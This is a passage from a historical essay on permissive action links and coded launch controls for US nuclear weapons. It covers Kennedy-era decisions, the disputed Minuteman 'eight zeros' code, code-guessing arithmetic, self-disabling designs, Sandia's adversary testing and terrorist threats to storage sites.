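None of the five programs included hardware for the Davy Crockett, a small nuclear projectile that a few infantrymen could fire from a recoilless gun at a target a mile or two away. Wiesner called the weapon a particularly difficult problem because it was small and the Army might deploy it close to the front.

Size was a difficulty because a lock takes up room in or on the weapon. Wiesner did not explain why forward deployment was a difficulty, but the problem was probably getting the code to the crew. A Davy Crockett crew would be at the far end of the communications network and close to the enemy, with very little time to wait for it.

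The people around Kennedy had already seen that this weapon was a special case. *NATO Nuclear Safeguards* included a draft letter for him to send to the secretary of defense, Robert McNamara. In it, Kennedy would mention Norstad's wish to keep nuclear weapons away from front-line units and ask what this would mean for weapons like the Davy Crockett, which only those units could use effectively. He would also raise the possibility of delaying their deployment at least until locks were available.

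A crew about to be overrun is the clearest example of the unauthorized use that Norstad feared, and Davy Crockett crews were the most likely to end up in that position. Kennedy's order applied to all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including the Davy Crockett, but the program he chose had no lock for it.

### Which adversary came first

Popular accounts often describe the PAL as a precaution against a rogue American officer. A common objection is that the original worry was about allies, and American officers were a real but secondary concern.

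The congressional record mostly supports the objection. Holifield, who had led the 1960 inspection, told Lemnitzer that he had wanted American control in case someone seized the weapons or there was a "colonel's revolt" in an allied country. He was especially worried about France. Gunmen had recently fired on President de Gaulle's car, and Holifield said one bullet had passed within inches of the president's head. Nobody knew who might take power if a later attempt succeeded.

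Holifield also complained that the administration had gone "a little bit further than we had anticipated" by including weapons on American ships and in purely American hands. The committee had pressed hardest for locks, but it had wanted selective protection against sabotage and espionage, not "the fail safe type of thing". By this he presumably meant a safeguard against Americans starting a war without orders. Lemnitzer thought locks could be useful in some places but questioned putting any on weapons that no foreigner could reach.

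But the idea of locking a weapon against a lone insider is older than the inspection. Two years before Agnew questioned the sentry, Fred Iklé wrote *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (1958) at RAND, a research institute that then worked mainly for the Air Force. The study proposed locks on the weapons themselves and more use of environmental sensors. A blog post called *Nuclear Explosion* reprints what appears to be his later recollection of the problem. According to this account, sometimes just one person, such as an airman, might have had access to a weapon and could have set it off alone. The account dates the end of unlocked weapons to 1957, which is too early for coded locks, so it may not be reliable on details, but it fits the subject of the 1958 study.

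It is harder to show that Iklé's study led to the PAL. Wilkes and Agnew seem to have arrived at the lock by a different route. Iklé may have influenced how officials thought about unauthorized use more than he influenced the device.

By late 1961, weapon designers were treating American and allied misuse as parts of the same problem. In one sentence about deliberate detonations, Sandia Corporation listed misjudgment by crews, enemy sabotage, psychotic action, and the takeover of weapons deployed with allied forces. It recommended that the government seriously consider coded controls for all weapons on ready alert and all weapons deployed with allies. This would have put locks on American alert weapons even where no allies were nearby.

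Wiesner's list is weaker evidence for the rogue-officer view than it may seem. The "individual psychotic" comes first, but Wiesner arranged the list by technical difficulty, so the order shows only that he thought this problem was the easiest to solve. The person also did not have to be American, since an allied pilot could have a breakdown too.

Kennedy's decision to cover American forces is better evidence, because it cost more than twice as much as covering allied weapons alone. He may well have accepted Acheson's argument that American units also needed firmer control in a crisis. But another possible reason is that the allies might have resented locks that applied only to them. Holifield said that officials from the White House, the Pentagon and the State Department had been defending a principle of "uniformity" in NATO's nuclear plans. After the United States decided not to give hydrogen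 bombs (two-stage weapons) to allied alert aircraft, it removed these bombs from its own alert units in NATO. Bundy had told the committee on May 1 that forces with the same mission should preferably have the same kinds of weapons, though he conceded that the principle was not absolute.

The order suggests that alliance politics mattered. Kennedy told McNamara to consult the secretary of state on the schedule because assigning some weapons to American forces and others to allies created political problems. The order's coverage of American weapons is therefore not enough to show that he distrusted American officers, though this doesn't prove that he included those weapons only for appearances.

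It seems most likely that the lone insider was an early subject of study, but that the government built and paid for the locks because of the allies. Even the smallest of the five programs covered allied weapons, and only the two most expensive covered American ones. Europe would also have been a strange place to start if Kennedy had mainly wanted to restrain American officers, because the Strategic Air Command's bombers and missiles in the United States had far more destructive power. Neither Wiesner's five programs nor Kennedy's order put locks on those weapons.

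## American officers and crews

The Strategic Air Command (SAC) kept bombers and missiles in the United States, where no ally could reach them but Americans might still misuse them. An unstable airman might act alone, a launch crew might act together, or a general might send an order that the president had not approved. A control that works against one of these threats may do nothing about the others.

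### A lone airman, a crew and a commander

The two-person rule works best against the lone airman. The launch equipment for the Minuteman, a long-range missile kept in underground silos, had the rule built in. Two officers in a control center had to turn two keys within a few seconds of each other, and the keys were several meters apart so that one person could not reach both. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist who has studied the history of nuclear locks, doubts that this worked as intended. In *When your security is too secure* (2025), he writes that every launch officer worked out how to turn both keys alone. He is repeating what he has read, and "every" is surely an exaggeration. But if even some officers could do this, the protection depended on the second officer being awake and paying attention.

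Bruce Blair was a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s and later campaigned for the elimination of nuclear weapons. Blair (2015) wrote that crews had been sleeping on duty all along, in blatant violation of the two-person rule, and that the Air Force knowingly ignored it.

Two officers who agree to launch can defeat the two-person rule, since both are authorized to be there and each can turn a key. To stop them, the system has to require either more people or something the crew does not have. Today's Minuteman force requires both. Ten officers control a squadron of 50 missiles, and a launch takes two "votes" (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020, *Right of Launch*). Each vote comes from a control center with a two-person crew, so a conspiracy would presumably need four people in two places. They would also need a code from outside to enable the missile. An officer who manages these codes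 told Air Force Global Strike Command, which now runs the missile force, that enabling a missile is like cocking a pistol, and the crews still have to launch it.

A commander does not need to break any of these rules. If a general sends an order that looks valid, loyal officers will check it and turn their keys, whether there are two of them or a hundred. Codes don't help if the general's headquarters has them. Bellovin says the government put coded switches on missiles in the United States to control launch crews, and that senior officers had access to the code numbers. To stop a commander, someone outside the commander's control has to keep the code or confirm the order. Even that would not stop a president, whose order is valid by definition.

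### General Power

General Thomas Power, who led SAC from 1957 to 1964, caused more worry than any other commander. SAC received its first long-range missiles during his command. From 1960 he was also the first director of the staff that planned targets for a strategic nuclear war, according to the National Security Archive.

A general who had served under Power later recalled, "I used to worry that General Power was not stable." The general also worried that Power controlled so many weapons, could launch the force under certain conditions, and knew it. Bellovin quotes the remark on his Columbia University web page about PALs. He also writes that more than one head of SAC was interested in starting a third world war, but his only support is the remark about Power.

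One subordinate's memory is thin evidence for such a serious charge about Power's state of mind, and the general did not describe any attempt to start a war. The remark is more useful as evidence that a senior officer inside SAC believed its commander could have launched the force, because "real positive control" came only later. Bellovin takes that phrase to mean PALs, although the coded switches on bombers and missiles would fit at least as well.

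The controls of the time did little against this danger. The War-Peace Switch on SAC's bombers required a second crew member to agree, but a crew that believed Power's order would have agreed. The remaining safeguards were Power's own restraint and the chance that the people who received his orders would be suspicious of them.

### The decision to wait on Minuteman

The first Minuteman missiles entered service during the Cuban missile crisis, and the force grew to 1,000 while Robert McNamara was secretary of defense. Officials considered early on whether to give them PALs. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), a memorandum dated August 10, put off any decision until officials had received a feasibility report and considered it properly. The locks for Europe, by contrast, already had the highest national priority.

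It was reasonable to ask whether locks were feasible for Minuteman missiles. In Europe, custodians could enter the code at the weapon, but a Minuteman crew works in a bunker away from its silos and has only minutes to launch. Any lock would have to open by remote control, on many missiles at once, and possibly during an attack.

But engineering probably does not explain why the wait lasted so long. Blair attributes the delay to SAC being much less concerned about an unauthorized launch than about a lock interfering with an authorized one. Bellovin adds that senior generals thought Kennedy was too young, too inexperienced and too liberal, and took his order for locks in Europe as a sign that he distrusted the military. This may explain some of the early resistance, but Kennedy died in November 1963 and SAC's missiles went without an effective code for more than a decade after that.

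According to Bellovin's Columbia University page, officials had recognized the insider threat by the early 1970s, which led them to install coded controls on the strategic bombers and missiles by 1976 or 1977. Bellovin's source is a private message from Blair, so the date does not independently confirm Blair's account.

### Locks on launchers and locks in warheads

Most of these controls were coded switch systems, not PALs in the strict sense. A coded switch system is part of the aircraft or launcher, whereas a PAL is in or on the weapon. The switch system keeps the crew from releasing or launching a weapon that may already be unlocked.

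The 1996 Department of Defense manual describes two such systems separately from PALs. With the Positive Enable System, the crew of a long-range land-based missile must enter a code before launch. The Code Enable System is for bombs and for cruise missiles on bombers and submarines. It requires a code to enable the circuits that prepare the weapon for arming.

The B-1 bomber shows how the two kinds of lock work together. Its crew cannot unlock the PALs from the cockpit, apparently because leaving out that feature saved money, so someone has to unlock them before an alert B-1 takes off. After that, the crew still needs a separate authorization code to use the weapons.

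Which lock is better depends on the adversary. Thieves who remove a bomb from an aircraft leave the aircraft's switch behind, but a PAL might still stop them. Against a missile crew, which does not need to remove anything, a lock on the launcher is better because it prevents the launch. A PAL could keep the warhead from exploding after an unauthorized launch, but the country under attack could not know that the warhead was locked and might well retaliate before it landed.

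A PAL in a missile warhead may not restrain the crew at all. Blair and colleagues write that silo and submarine missiles have PALs, but that these are unlocked by the time the warheads go onto the missiles, so the PALs protect the warheads only in transport and storage.

### The eight zeros

The best-known story about American nuclear codes, that the code for the Minuteman missiles was 00000000, comes from *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004), a column about a conversation with McNamara. McNamara told Blair that he had personally made sure the Minuteman force had PALs, and that he considered them essential. Blair replied that the locks had been installed, but everyone knew the combination. SAC had quietly set them to zeros to get around the safeguard, and the launch checklist required crews to check that no other digit had been dialed in. McNamara said he was "absolutely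 shocked and outraged" and asked who had authorized it.

About ten years later, the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether the story was true. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) quotes the military's answer: "A code consisting of eight zeros has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile.

Blair responded with the Air Force's own technical manuals. The manual in effect from June 1973 shows a "launch enable panel" with eight small numbered wheels and gives their normal setting as 00000000. To enable the missiles, a crew member turned a switch on the panel 45 degrees. The launch checklist had no step for entering a code first. SAC replaced the panels in 1977. In the March 1978 manual, the normal setting is a row of alternating P's and 7's, and the checklist has a new step for entering an unlock code before turning the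 switch. Blair complained that the Air Force had shown Congress the new panel without mentioning the change.

SAC's official history for 1977, which Blair also quotes, is even better evidence. It describes a program called Rivet Save, through which SAC wanted to save money by having fewer missile crews. Each crew would then be on alert more often, and to compensate, SAC wanted to let one officer sleep during the shift. That would leave a single officer awake with the means to launch, so SAC planned to end each control center's "independent launch capability" by taking the enable code out of the center and installing a panel that needed a code sent with the launch order. The enable code must therefore have been in the control centers before this change.

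Critics often object that Blair confused two kinds of device, because he called the Minuteman locks PALs even though the panel controlled the launch and not the warhead. Bellovin's distinction between PALs and coded switch systems supports this criticism. A declassified Energy Department list, *Contemporary Electro-Mechanical Control Systems*, also supports it, since it names the weapons that had coded switches or combination locks and includes no warhead for a long-range missile. But the same list uses "coded switches" and "permissive action links" as two names for one thing, so Blair was not the only one to use the term loosely.

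Correcting the name doesn't change most of Blair's claim. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) states that the launch code for the strategic missiles was 00000000, and in 2025 Bellovin still accepted that real codes came only later.

The Air Force's denial could still be literally true. According to the 1973 manual, turning the switch made a "secure code" available to the next panel. Perhaps the equipment already held the missiles' real code, and the zeros were the setting that released it. In that case, eight zeros would never have enabled a missile, but the crew would still have had everything it needed to launch. Together, the manuals and the SAC history are strong evidence that before 1977 crews needed no code from outside to launch.

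Blair's account of SAC's motives is less well supported. The manuals do not show that SAC chose the zeros to defeat a safeguard, and Blair is the only source for McNamara's reaction. It is also uncertain why SAC adopted real codes in 1977. After leaving the Air Force in 1974, Blair had urged it, directly and through members of Congress, to consider how terrorists might seize a launch center, and in 1977 he published an article about this with Garry Brewer. Bellovin credits Blair's complaints for the change. They may have helped, but the SAC history suggests that the main reason was staffing. SAC had long seen codes as a threat to readiness, and seems to have accepted one when it made smaller crews possible.

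### Pershing II and unauthorized launch

In the early 1980s, the Army was preparing to deploy the Pershing II, a medium-range missile whose warhead had a PAL. The Pentagon's safety rules also covered deliberate launches without orders. Analysts kept the methods of their "deliberate unauthorized launch" studies secret, because a good study is also a guide to getting past the safeguards.

Stevens recalls that these studies had concentrated on weapons without PALs, mostly bombers and ballistic missiles. If a weapon had a PAL, people tended to see an unauthorized launch as mainly the Defense Department's concern, because the warhead would not explode. Stevens was the technical adviser for the Pershing II safety review, planned for March 1983, and a proposed exercise alarmed him.

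The Army's analysts had studied practice launches of an earlier Pershing missile and found that crews' mistakes during the countdown caused many of the failures. They therefore wanted crews to rehearse almost the whole procedure, down to one second before launch. Crews could do this on a missile that was on alert, with its igniters installed and a real nuclear warhead attached. They would remove the pins that held the missile to its launcher and turn the launch key, but they would enter simulated codes, and the PAL would stay locked.

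Stevens thought the idea was so absurd that someone would drop it during the Pentagon's reviews, but nobody did. He drafted a statement that the exercise lacked adequate protection against a nuclear detonation and an unauthorized launch, and recommended deleting the exercise. The review group rejected his statement by five votes to two, with only the representatives of the Department of Energy and the Defense Nuclear Agency supporting it, and it became an official minority opinion.

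The Army's aim was reasonable, because a crew that makes mistakes in a real countdown can fail to carry out a valid order. Stevens's concern about launch seems stronger than his concern about detonation, since the PAL would stay locked throughout. The missile also had a safety device in its first stage that needed a coded signal, partly thanks to Army captain John Hogan. But the exercise would have removed several barriers at once and made it routine to turn the launch key on a live missile.

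Shortly before the review, Hogan had also helped persuade the contractor, Martin Marietta, to study unauthorized launch. Similar studies of the Army's nuclear weapon systems followed in 1984 and 1985. Stevens leaves their findings to a separate report, but the timing suggests that Pershing II prompted the studies.

At about the same time, Sandia began to study a different insider, the programmer. From 1983 to 1985, a team of four examined whether someone could hide instructions in software to bypass a weapon's safety or use controls. One member, James Gosler, wrote a program and announced that it contained a malicious routine. Specialists playing the attacker searched for the routine but couldn't find it. After Gosler demonstrated it to Sandia's senior managers, Stevens thought there was little left to debate about whether they could rely on software with very high confidence. A two-person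 rule at the weapon would not help against a programmer who might never go near it.

### Why the Navy waited until the 1990s

The Navy's missile submarines went without coded controls for longer than the Air Force's missiles did. Bellovin gives three reasons on his Columbia University page: an enemy was unlikely to capture a weapon at sea, no foreigners had custody of one, and communication with submarines was difficult. PALs came into use only when certain weapons, such as nuclear depth charges, went ashore.

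Getting an unlock code to a submarine was a serious problem. The radio system that could reach deeply submerged submarines carried only about one bit a minute. A six-digit code contains about 20 bits, so sending one that way would take about 20 minutes. Submarines could also receive faster signals, but the Navy had to plan for the loss of its transmitters. Missile submarines are supposed to survive an attack that destroys much else, and one waiting for a code from a destroyed headquarters could not launch its missiles.

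The Navy relied instead on many people. Launching a missile required announcements over the public address system, several different keys and the participation of most of the crew. This protects much better than two keys against a lone sailor or a small group, because the others would notice and could refuse to do their part. It is weaker against a captain who presents a convincing false order, since most of the crew would be helping in good faith. It also fails if the crew as a whole decides to launch.

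According to the World Socialist Web Site (2007), a "fail-safe commission" under President George H. W. Bush ended the Navy's exemption in 1991, and all submarine missiles had the new control by 1997. The article calls the control a PAL and is careless about some other details, but Bellovin gives the same completion date. He describes the control as apparently similar to the coded switch systems on aircraft and missiles, which seems more likely than a PAL because its purpose was to restrain a crew. Requiring a code from outside addresses the weakness of relying on many people, because a crew deceived by a false order still cannot launch without the code. The end of the Cold War probably also made the Navy less worried about a short delay.

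Coded switches restrain crews best before the first authorized launch. For a limited strike, the president can have headquarters send a code that unlocks only particular missiles for particular targets. But Blair and colleagues warn that a president who feared losing communications might also release a universal code, which unlocks everything. Crews and their headquarters could then launch further strikes without asking the president. Taking that ability back would mean physically delivering new codes and equipment, which often takes a full day at a missile base and could take weeks for a submarine at sea.

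## Capture by an enemy or terrorists

An enemy army that overran a storage site, or terrorists who stole a bomb, could move it somewhere quiet and work on it for weeks. They might have good tools and trained engineers, and lack only the code. An allied pilot or missile crew would have had only minutes to misuse a weapon, with other people nearby who might step in. Wiesner's fourth objective covered the threat of capture, and he accepted in 1962 that the available locks could not fully meet it.

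### Finding the code or bypassing the lock

Someone without the code can try to find it or to bypass the lock, just as a car thief can pick the ignition lock or hot-wire the car.

Weapon designers saw from the beginning that bypass would be the main problem. Adding digits to the code makes it harder to guess, but does nothing against someone who ignores the lock and works on the rest of the weapon. People with enough time can take almost anything apart, and their tools improve over the decades that a weapon stays in service, while the weapon changes very little.

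The designers' first defense was to make the lock hard to reach. They put later PALs deep inside the weapon, so an attacker would have to take much of it apart and then get it working again, which one designer compared to taking out a patient's tonsils from the wrong end.

### Code length and limits on tries

Guessing is the one part of the problem that allows exact arithmetic. Suppose a lock has N possible codes, of which m are valid, and an attacker makes k different tries. The chance of success is then about:

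P(success) ≈ k × m / N

The formula is exact when only one code is valid, and a good approximation otherwise as long as the result is small.

An attacker who gets one try at a four-digit code, as on Category A and B locks, has a one in 10,000 chance of guessing it. Category D locks, originally designed for the Lance missile's warhead, have six-digit codes and accept any of six valid codes, so the chance is six in a million, or about one in 167,000. Several valid codes let a headquarters unlock some groups of weapons and leave others locked, but having six makes a lucky guess six times as likely as having one. A twelve-digit code, as on Category F locks, reduces the chance to one in a trillion if only one code is valid. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997) lists Category F as accepting several codes too, so the real chance is probably a few in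 a trillion.

These figures are not reassuring by themselves, because people who have captured a weapon can keep trying codes for as long as the lock lets them. The table compares ten tries with an unlimited number, at two speeds. The first is one try every 30 seconds, about the fastest the original switches could respond. The second is 1,000 tries a second, an invented figure for an electronic lock that responds almost instantly.

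| Code | Chance on one try | Chance in ten tries | Trying every code, one per 30 seconds | Trying every code, 1,000 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four digits, one valid code | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3.5 days | 10 seconds |
| Six digits, six valid codes | 6 in a million | 60 in a million | 347 days | 17 minutes |
| Twelve digits, one valid code | 1 in a trillion | 10 in a trillion | about 950,000 years | about 32 years |

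With six valid codes among a million, an attacker would find one after about 143,000 tries on average, which would take 50 days at the slower speed.

Without a limit on tries, a longer code only delays the attacker, and a faster way of entering codes can remove much of that delay. A four-digit lock that stops accepting codes after ten wrong tries leaves a one in 1,000 chance of success, however long the attacker has. A six-digit lock without a limit has 100 times as many possible codes, but an attacker who tries a new one every 30 seconds is certain to open it within a year.

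Code length still matters when the number of tries is limited, particularly if an enemy captures many weapons that share a code. A hundred weapons with ten tries each would allow 1,000 tries, which gives a one in ten chance of guessing a four-digit code but only a one in a billion chance of guessing a twelve-digit code.

Category A locks did not limit the number of tries at the code, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. A later version of Category B did, although its codes still had only four digits. Categories C, D and F also limited tries. (Category C, which some lists leave out, was a six-digit lock with a single code.) The number of tries allowed is not public, so the ten in the table is only an example.

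A limit on code attempts reduces readiness, because a frightened crew can mistype a code too. It also lets an enemy who cannot use a weapon easily disable it by entering wrong codes. How serious this is depends on what happens after the last try, and descriptions differ. In some, the lock shuts until someone resets it, which makes a crew's mistakes easier to fix. In others, the weapon stops working permanently and has to go back to the factory, which is safer against captors who might learn how to do a reset.

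The military also changes the codes regularly, so a stolen code eventually stops working. But it cannot change the code of a weapon an enemy already has, and a code stolen along with the weapon therefore stays valid.

### Weapons that ruin themselves

The research Kennedy ordered in June 1962 included mechanisms that would make a weapon destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock. Livermore had begun such work the year before. Its scientists had given up on an indestructible lock and wanted to make the weapon useless to anyone who attacked it.

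A lock is much harder to bypass if the attacker's first mistake ruins the weapon. The attacker can't learn from mistakes and try again on the same weapon, as they could with an ordinary lock. They have to get everything right without practice, or capture several weapons and sacrifice some of them.

By the middle of 1963 the AEC had moved the work from Livermore to Sandia. Stevens calls this an unusually good time for such research. The United States had stopped atmospheric nuclear tests, which freed many technical staff, and Congress wanted vigorous weapons research as a condition of the test ban treaty. Advanced development grew from perhaps 10 to 15 percent of Sandia's research and development to more than 40 percent, and use control was one of its main subjects.

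The researchers showed by 1964 that the approach would work and finished the main projects in about 1965. Although the president had called the research urgent, no weapon program had asked for the technology, and Sandia shelved it until a program might want it. One reason for the lack of demand may be that the laboratories had very few new weapons to design in the mid-1960s, and a system like this was much easier to build into a new weapon than to add to an old one.

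Self-disabling designs eventually reached the stockpile in weapons with Category D and F locks. Weapons designed for Category D included later versions of the B61 bomb, the Lance warhead and newer artillery shells. In published descriptions, a protective barrier surrounds the weapon or its lock, and penetrating the barrier causes irreparable damage. By 1987 some specialists believed that even people with a captured weapon, a set of drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not set off the weapon without the code.

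Officials have described the protection PALs offer in stronger and weaker terms. Sandia National Laboratories' *Always/Never*, an announcement of its documentary on nuclear safety, describes PALs as a barrier "to prevent an unauthorized person" with access to a weapon from using it. The Department of Defense used the weaker word "delay" in its 1996 manual, and Admiral Gerald Miller told a House subcommittee in 1976 that PALs were there to "reduce the probability" of an unauthorized detonation. "Delay" seems the more accurate word for the early locks. It may be too weak for a weapon that ruins itself, but the evidence that such a weapon prevents unauthorized use is secret, so outsiders have to take the designers' word for it.

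A self-disabling weapon also faces the always/never problem, because it has to distinguish an attack from rough handling. If it is too sensitive, a maintenance mistake could ruin a good weapon, and the military might find this out only when it needed the weapon. A careful attacker might get through if it is not sensitive enough.

### Playing the attacker

The specification for an ordinary weapon part lists the conditions it must survive, such as heat and shock. According to Stevens, Sandia's engineers had no such performance standard for designing or testing the self-disabling systems, because nobody had defined the threats or the right responses to them. General Taylor had noticed much the same gap when he visited the laboratories in 1962.

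Sandia responded by setting up a "counter-effort" division under Gus Simmons to try to defeat its own designs, and adversary simulation, or blackhatting, became a regular part of the work. The designer was called the "whitehat" and the person playing the adversary was called the "blackhat". Stevens distinguishes between using the results for design analysis, to find weaknesses so the designer can remove them, and for effectiveness assessment, to estimate how much protection the finished design gives.

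John Kane, the insider who had picked the prototype PAL after the National Security Agency's codebreakers failed, was one of the division's first tutors. Wilkes, who invented the lock, later switched from designing locks to attacking the more advanced systems. Stevens rates a tester's expertise above independence because of Kane's success.

One episode is not much evidence for a general rule. The codebreakers had only about two weeks, and Kane may have had longer. As the inventor's colleague, he probably also knew things about the switch that the codebreakers had to work out for themselves. An ordinary thief would not know these things, so an insider's test may make the lock look weaker than it would be in practice. But a government that had captured several weapons could learn a great deal by taking some of them apart, so Kane is a fairly realistic stand-in for its engineers.

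Specialists who have spent their careers on the same devices tend to share assumptions. Sandia worried that its staff were too specialized in nuclear weapons, so it hired two outside organizations, the Stanford Research Institute and a small local firm called Braddock, Dunn and McDonald. They attacked the two leading candidate technologies between July 1963 and November 1965. Sandia also kept its own blackhats. When electromechanical and electronic switches were competing to become the next PAL, Kane attacked the first kind, and Chuck Gross, an electronics specialist from the same department as the designers, attacked the second.

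Useful expertise can also come from outside the weapons business. In a safety review of the Navy's Polaris missile that began around 1970, an AEC representative, Richard Shay, argued that a knowledgeable crew member might be able to tamper with the launch circuits despite their metal shields. The other members who had backed Shay withdrew their support once the Navy promised some changes. Stevens recognized the shield material from an earlier job at an oil refinery and put Shay in touch with Sandia's metallurgists. The metallurgists demonstrated that the shields gave less protection than assumed, and the Navy had to make changes that cost millions of dollars.

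The best tester probably depends on the purpose of the test. For a design analysis, an insider like Kane has a clear advantage, because the goal is to find as many flaws as possible before the weapon goes into production. An effectiveness assessment has to convince people who did not build the lock, and they have good reason to be wary of a verdict from the designer's own department. In either case, a failed attack shows only that those testers failed in the time they had, not how likely the next attacker is to fail.

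Sandia disbanded the group that tested the self-disabling systems when the development projects ended. By 1981 it again had a division doing this kind of testing, on PAL hardware, and Stevens was preparing to take over that division. He defined adversary simulation to cover only the hardware, not the management of codes. A team could therefore conclude that a lock was very strong without asking whether an enemy might get the code from someone who had it.

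### Disabling or destroying weapons before capture

If guards saw that they were about to lose a site, they could also make the weapons useless before the enemy arrived, as armies once did by spiking their cannons. By 1961 the American military had a manual for the emergency destruction of nuclear weapons. Troops would set off explosive charges fastened to the outside of every weapon in the store, or burn the weapons as a last resort.

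In the late 1960s Stevens toured storage sites in Europe with Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for nuclear weapons. Walske apparently required the services to be able to destroy the weapons at a site promptly when ordered. Troops practiced this at every site on the tour, and their efficiency impressed Stevens. Afterwards he realized how much damage the surroundings would suffer if troops actually destroyed all the weapons at a site. Destroying a weapon could scatter its plutonium, and many of the sites were in the countries the weapons were supposed to defend.

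A worse possibility was a nuclear detonation. In 1960 Los Alamos had found that, with certain designs, the explosion of one weapon could affect others nearby in a way that raised this concern, which became known as the "popcorn" problem. In 1964 the Army became worried about mass destruction at its storage sites, and Sandia offered to develop a firing system that would put delays between the charges. Sandia tested prototypes, but the Army did not accept the offer. In 1975 Los Alamos and Livermore told the government that new calculations pointed to a possible problem, and a new study of storage arrangements took until 1977.

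A commander would therefore have found it very hard to decide when to order emergency destruction, because acting too early would waste the weapons and contaminate an ally's territory needlessly, while waiting too long would leave the enemy with working bombs.

Command disablement is a less violent alternative. The Department of Defense's 1996 manual defines it as a feature that disables critical parts of the warhead when activated. Because it does much less damage to the surroundings, a commander can use it earlier and with less hesitation. But Stevens defines it as making parts of a weapon inoperable for a period of time against a specific threat, which suggests that a capable enemy might eventually repair the weapon.

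Emergency destruction and command disablement both depend on custodians who are alive, free and willing to act. That is a reasonable assumption if an army is advancing and they have some warning, but not if attackers surprise them at night or if they are helping to steal the weapon. The manual lists "active protection systems" for this kind of case. These may detect tampering and disable the warhead without anyone's order.

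### Terrorism and the storage sites

Lock designers in the early 1960s mostly had soldiers and governments in mind. Terrorism became a major concern for American officials in the following decade. One study for the government counted seven times as many terrorist incidents in 1969–1973 as in 1964–1968. The Sun Journal's *Nixon era task force foresaw terror threat* (2005) reports that experts on a panel set up under President Nixon worried that terrorists could use stolen nuclear material to spread radioactivity over a city. A White House official wrote to Henry Kissinger in November 1972 that this was "a real threat, not science fiction".

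The official was writing about loose material, which got most of the attention. Blair and Brewer (1977), in *The Terrorist Threat to World Nuclear Programs*, complained that policy and research dealt almost entirely with terrorists who might build their own bomb, and hardly at all with the theft of a finished one. One reason for this focus was the loss of more than 200 pounds of weapons-grade uranium from a Pennsylvania fuel plant in 1965. Investigators found no evidence of theft and thought the plant had probably thrown the uranium out as scrap, but the case led the AEC to set up a new office for safeguards. Another reason was confidence in the military and its locks. Blair and Brewer quote a writer who in 1975 considered theft of a finished weapon the least likely route for terrorists, partly because of "sophisticated lock systems". The PAL may have made people less worried about theft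 even though it does nothing to prevent it.

Some members of Congress were still worried. Senators John Pastore and Howard Baker visited NATO sites in March 1973 to look at security. According to the Department of Defense history, they questioned whether nuclear depth bombs at one site were useful enough to justify the risk of keeping them there. Pastore and Representative Clarence Long later criticized the protection of weapons sites, mainly those overseas. In the same year, Walske gave Congress the Pentagon's standards for guarding nuclear weapons and details of its safeguards for moving them.

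In August 1973 the Joint Chiefs asked to move antisubmarine weapons out of a site because it was vulnerable to intruders and dissidents. (The declassified history does not name the site.) Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger agreed the next month and asked for the recommendations of a worldwide security review.

Officials responded with locks as well as guards. As defense secretary, Melvin Laird had wanted PALs on all nuclear weapons on foreign soil. The deployment plan that Nixon approved in July 1973 moved toward that goal by continuing to install PALs in NATO Europe and extending them to some antisubmarine weapons, a type that the Navy had usually kept without locks. In December 1974, the military removed every weapon without a PAL from one overseas location.

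Other changes were meant to keep attackers out or catch them early. During the Vietnam War, Sandia had developed sensors to detect intruders, and as the war wound down it adapted them to guard fixed sites. In late 1973 it began a joint program with the Air Force for nuclear storage sites around the world. The equipment included closed-circuit television and sensors inside and outside the buildings, and it eventually went to more than fifty sites. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, an engineer describes how officials in Europe went from site to site looking for solutions, mainly to protect nuclear weapons.

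Earlier oversight of security had been patchy. The Pentagon's rules required the groups that reviewed weapon safety to also consider security, but Stevens calls this requirement "largely a joke". The groups noted that a site had fences and badges and let the services' inspectors judge whether these were good enough. A study for the Joint Chiefs in 1975–1977 was supposed to cover safety, security and control, but Stevens says it concentrated on use control and largely ignored security.

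The simplest way to make the weapons easier to guard was to store them in fewer places. The Joint Chiefs reviewed the storage sites one by one and proposed closures in January 1976, and the secretary of defense approved some of them that November. Terrorism was only one reason for the closures, as the military was also replacing old missiles, saving money and preparing for arms control talks. But when officials argued for withdrawing weapons from one country, they listed congressional concern about international terrorism and a takeover by the host country among their reasons.

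Consolidation had a military drawback, because an enemy can destroy a few large sites more easily than many small ones. General Stevenson's argument for PALs was that locks would let commanders do the opposite and spread their weapons out. In January 1977 the secretary of defense suggested delaying the closure of seven sites in central Europe and reconsidering how to balance security against the weapons' chances of surviving an attack.

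In the same month, members of the Baader-Meinhof Gang, a West German terrorist group, reportedly attacked an American nuclear storage site at Giessen. The story in *When Terrorists were West Germans* (Krepon, 2010) comes from William Burns, who commanded the base at the time. The attackers tried to blow up a fuel tank as a diversion, but they had misread its gauge, and the tank was too close to empty to produce the fire they expected. They still got through the outer perimeter, but guards stopped them in a gunfight before they reached the weapons area. The account depends on Burns's memory alone. If it is accurate, the guards, with some help from luck, stopped the attack before it could test the locks on the weapons.

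Weapons in the United States had a different weakness. In the 1970s, thousands of visitors a year could enter the underground centers that controlled the Minuteman missiles without security clearance. According to Blair and Brewer, visitors only had to give a name and social security number, which usually nobody checked. Up to about eight people could enter together. The two officers on duty were responsible for their guests, but Blair and Brewer thought the officers could no more stop a group of armed attackers than an airline crew could stop hijackers. Help might take hours to arrive. The Air Force told Blair and Brewer that it had corrected any weaknesses but would not say how, so they warned readers not to assume that these conditions still applied.

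Blair and Brewer's first recommendation was a PAL-type system. They argued that if the code came only from a high level of command, terrorists who seized a launch center could not launch anything. But they said the system would not make a center harder to seize or a warhead harder to steal, so they wanted stricter screening and an end to the visits as well.

A lock cannot easily stop terrorists from making threats with a stolen warhead or a captured launch center. Even if they could not use it, a government that was not completely sure of its locks might give in as though the threat were real. Officials who did trust the locks would still have to convince a frightened public, and perhaps a foreign government, that the locks would hold, without revealing how they worked.

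## The code holders and the president

Even a lock that nobody can bypass stops only people who don't have the code. Wiesner left open who would hold the code in the memorandum attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), and the possible holders included even the American custodian on the spot.

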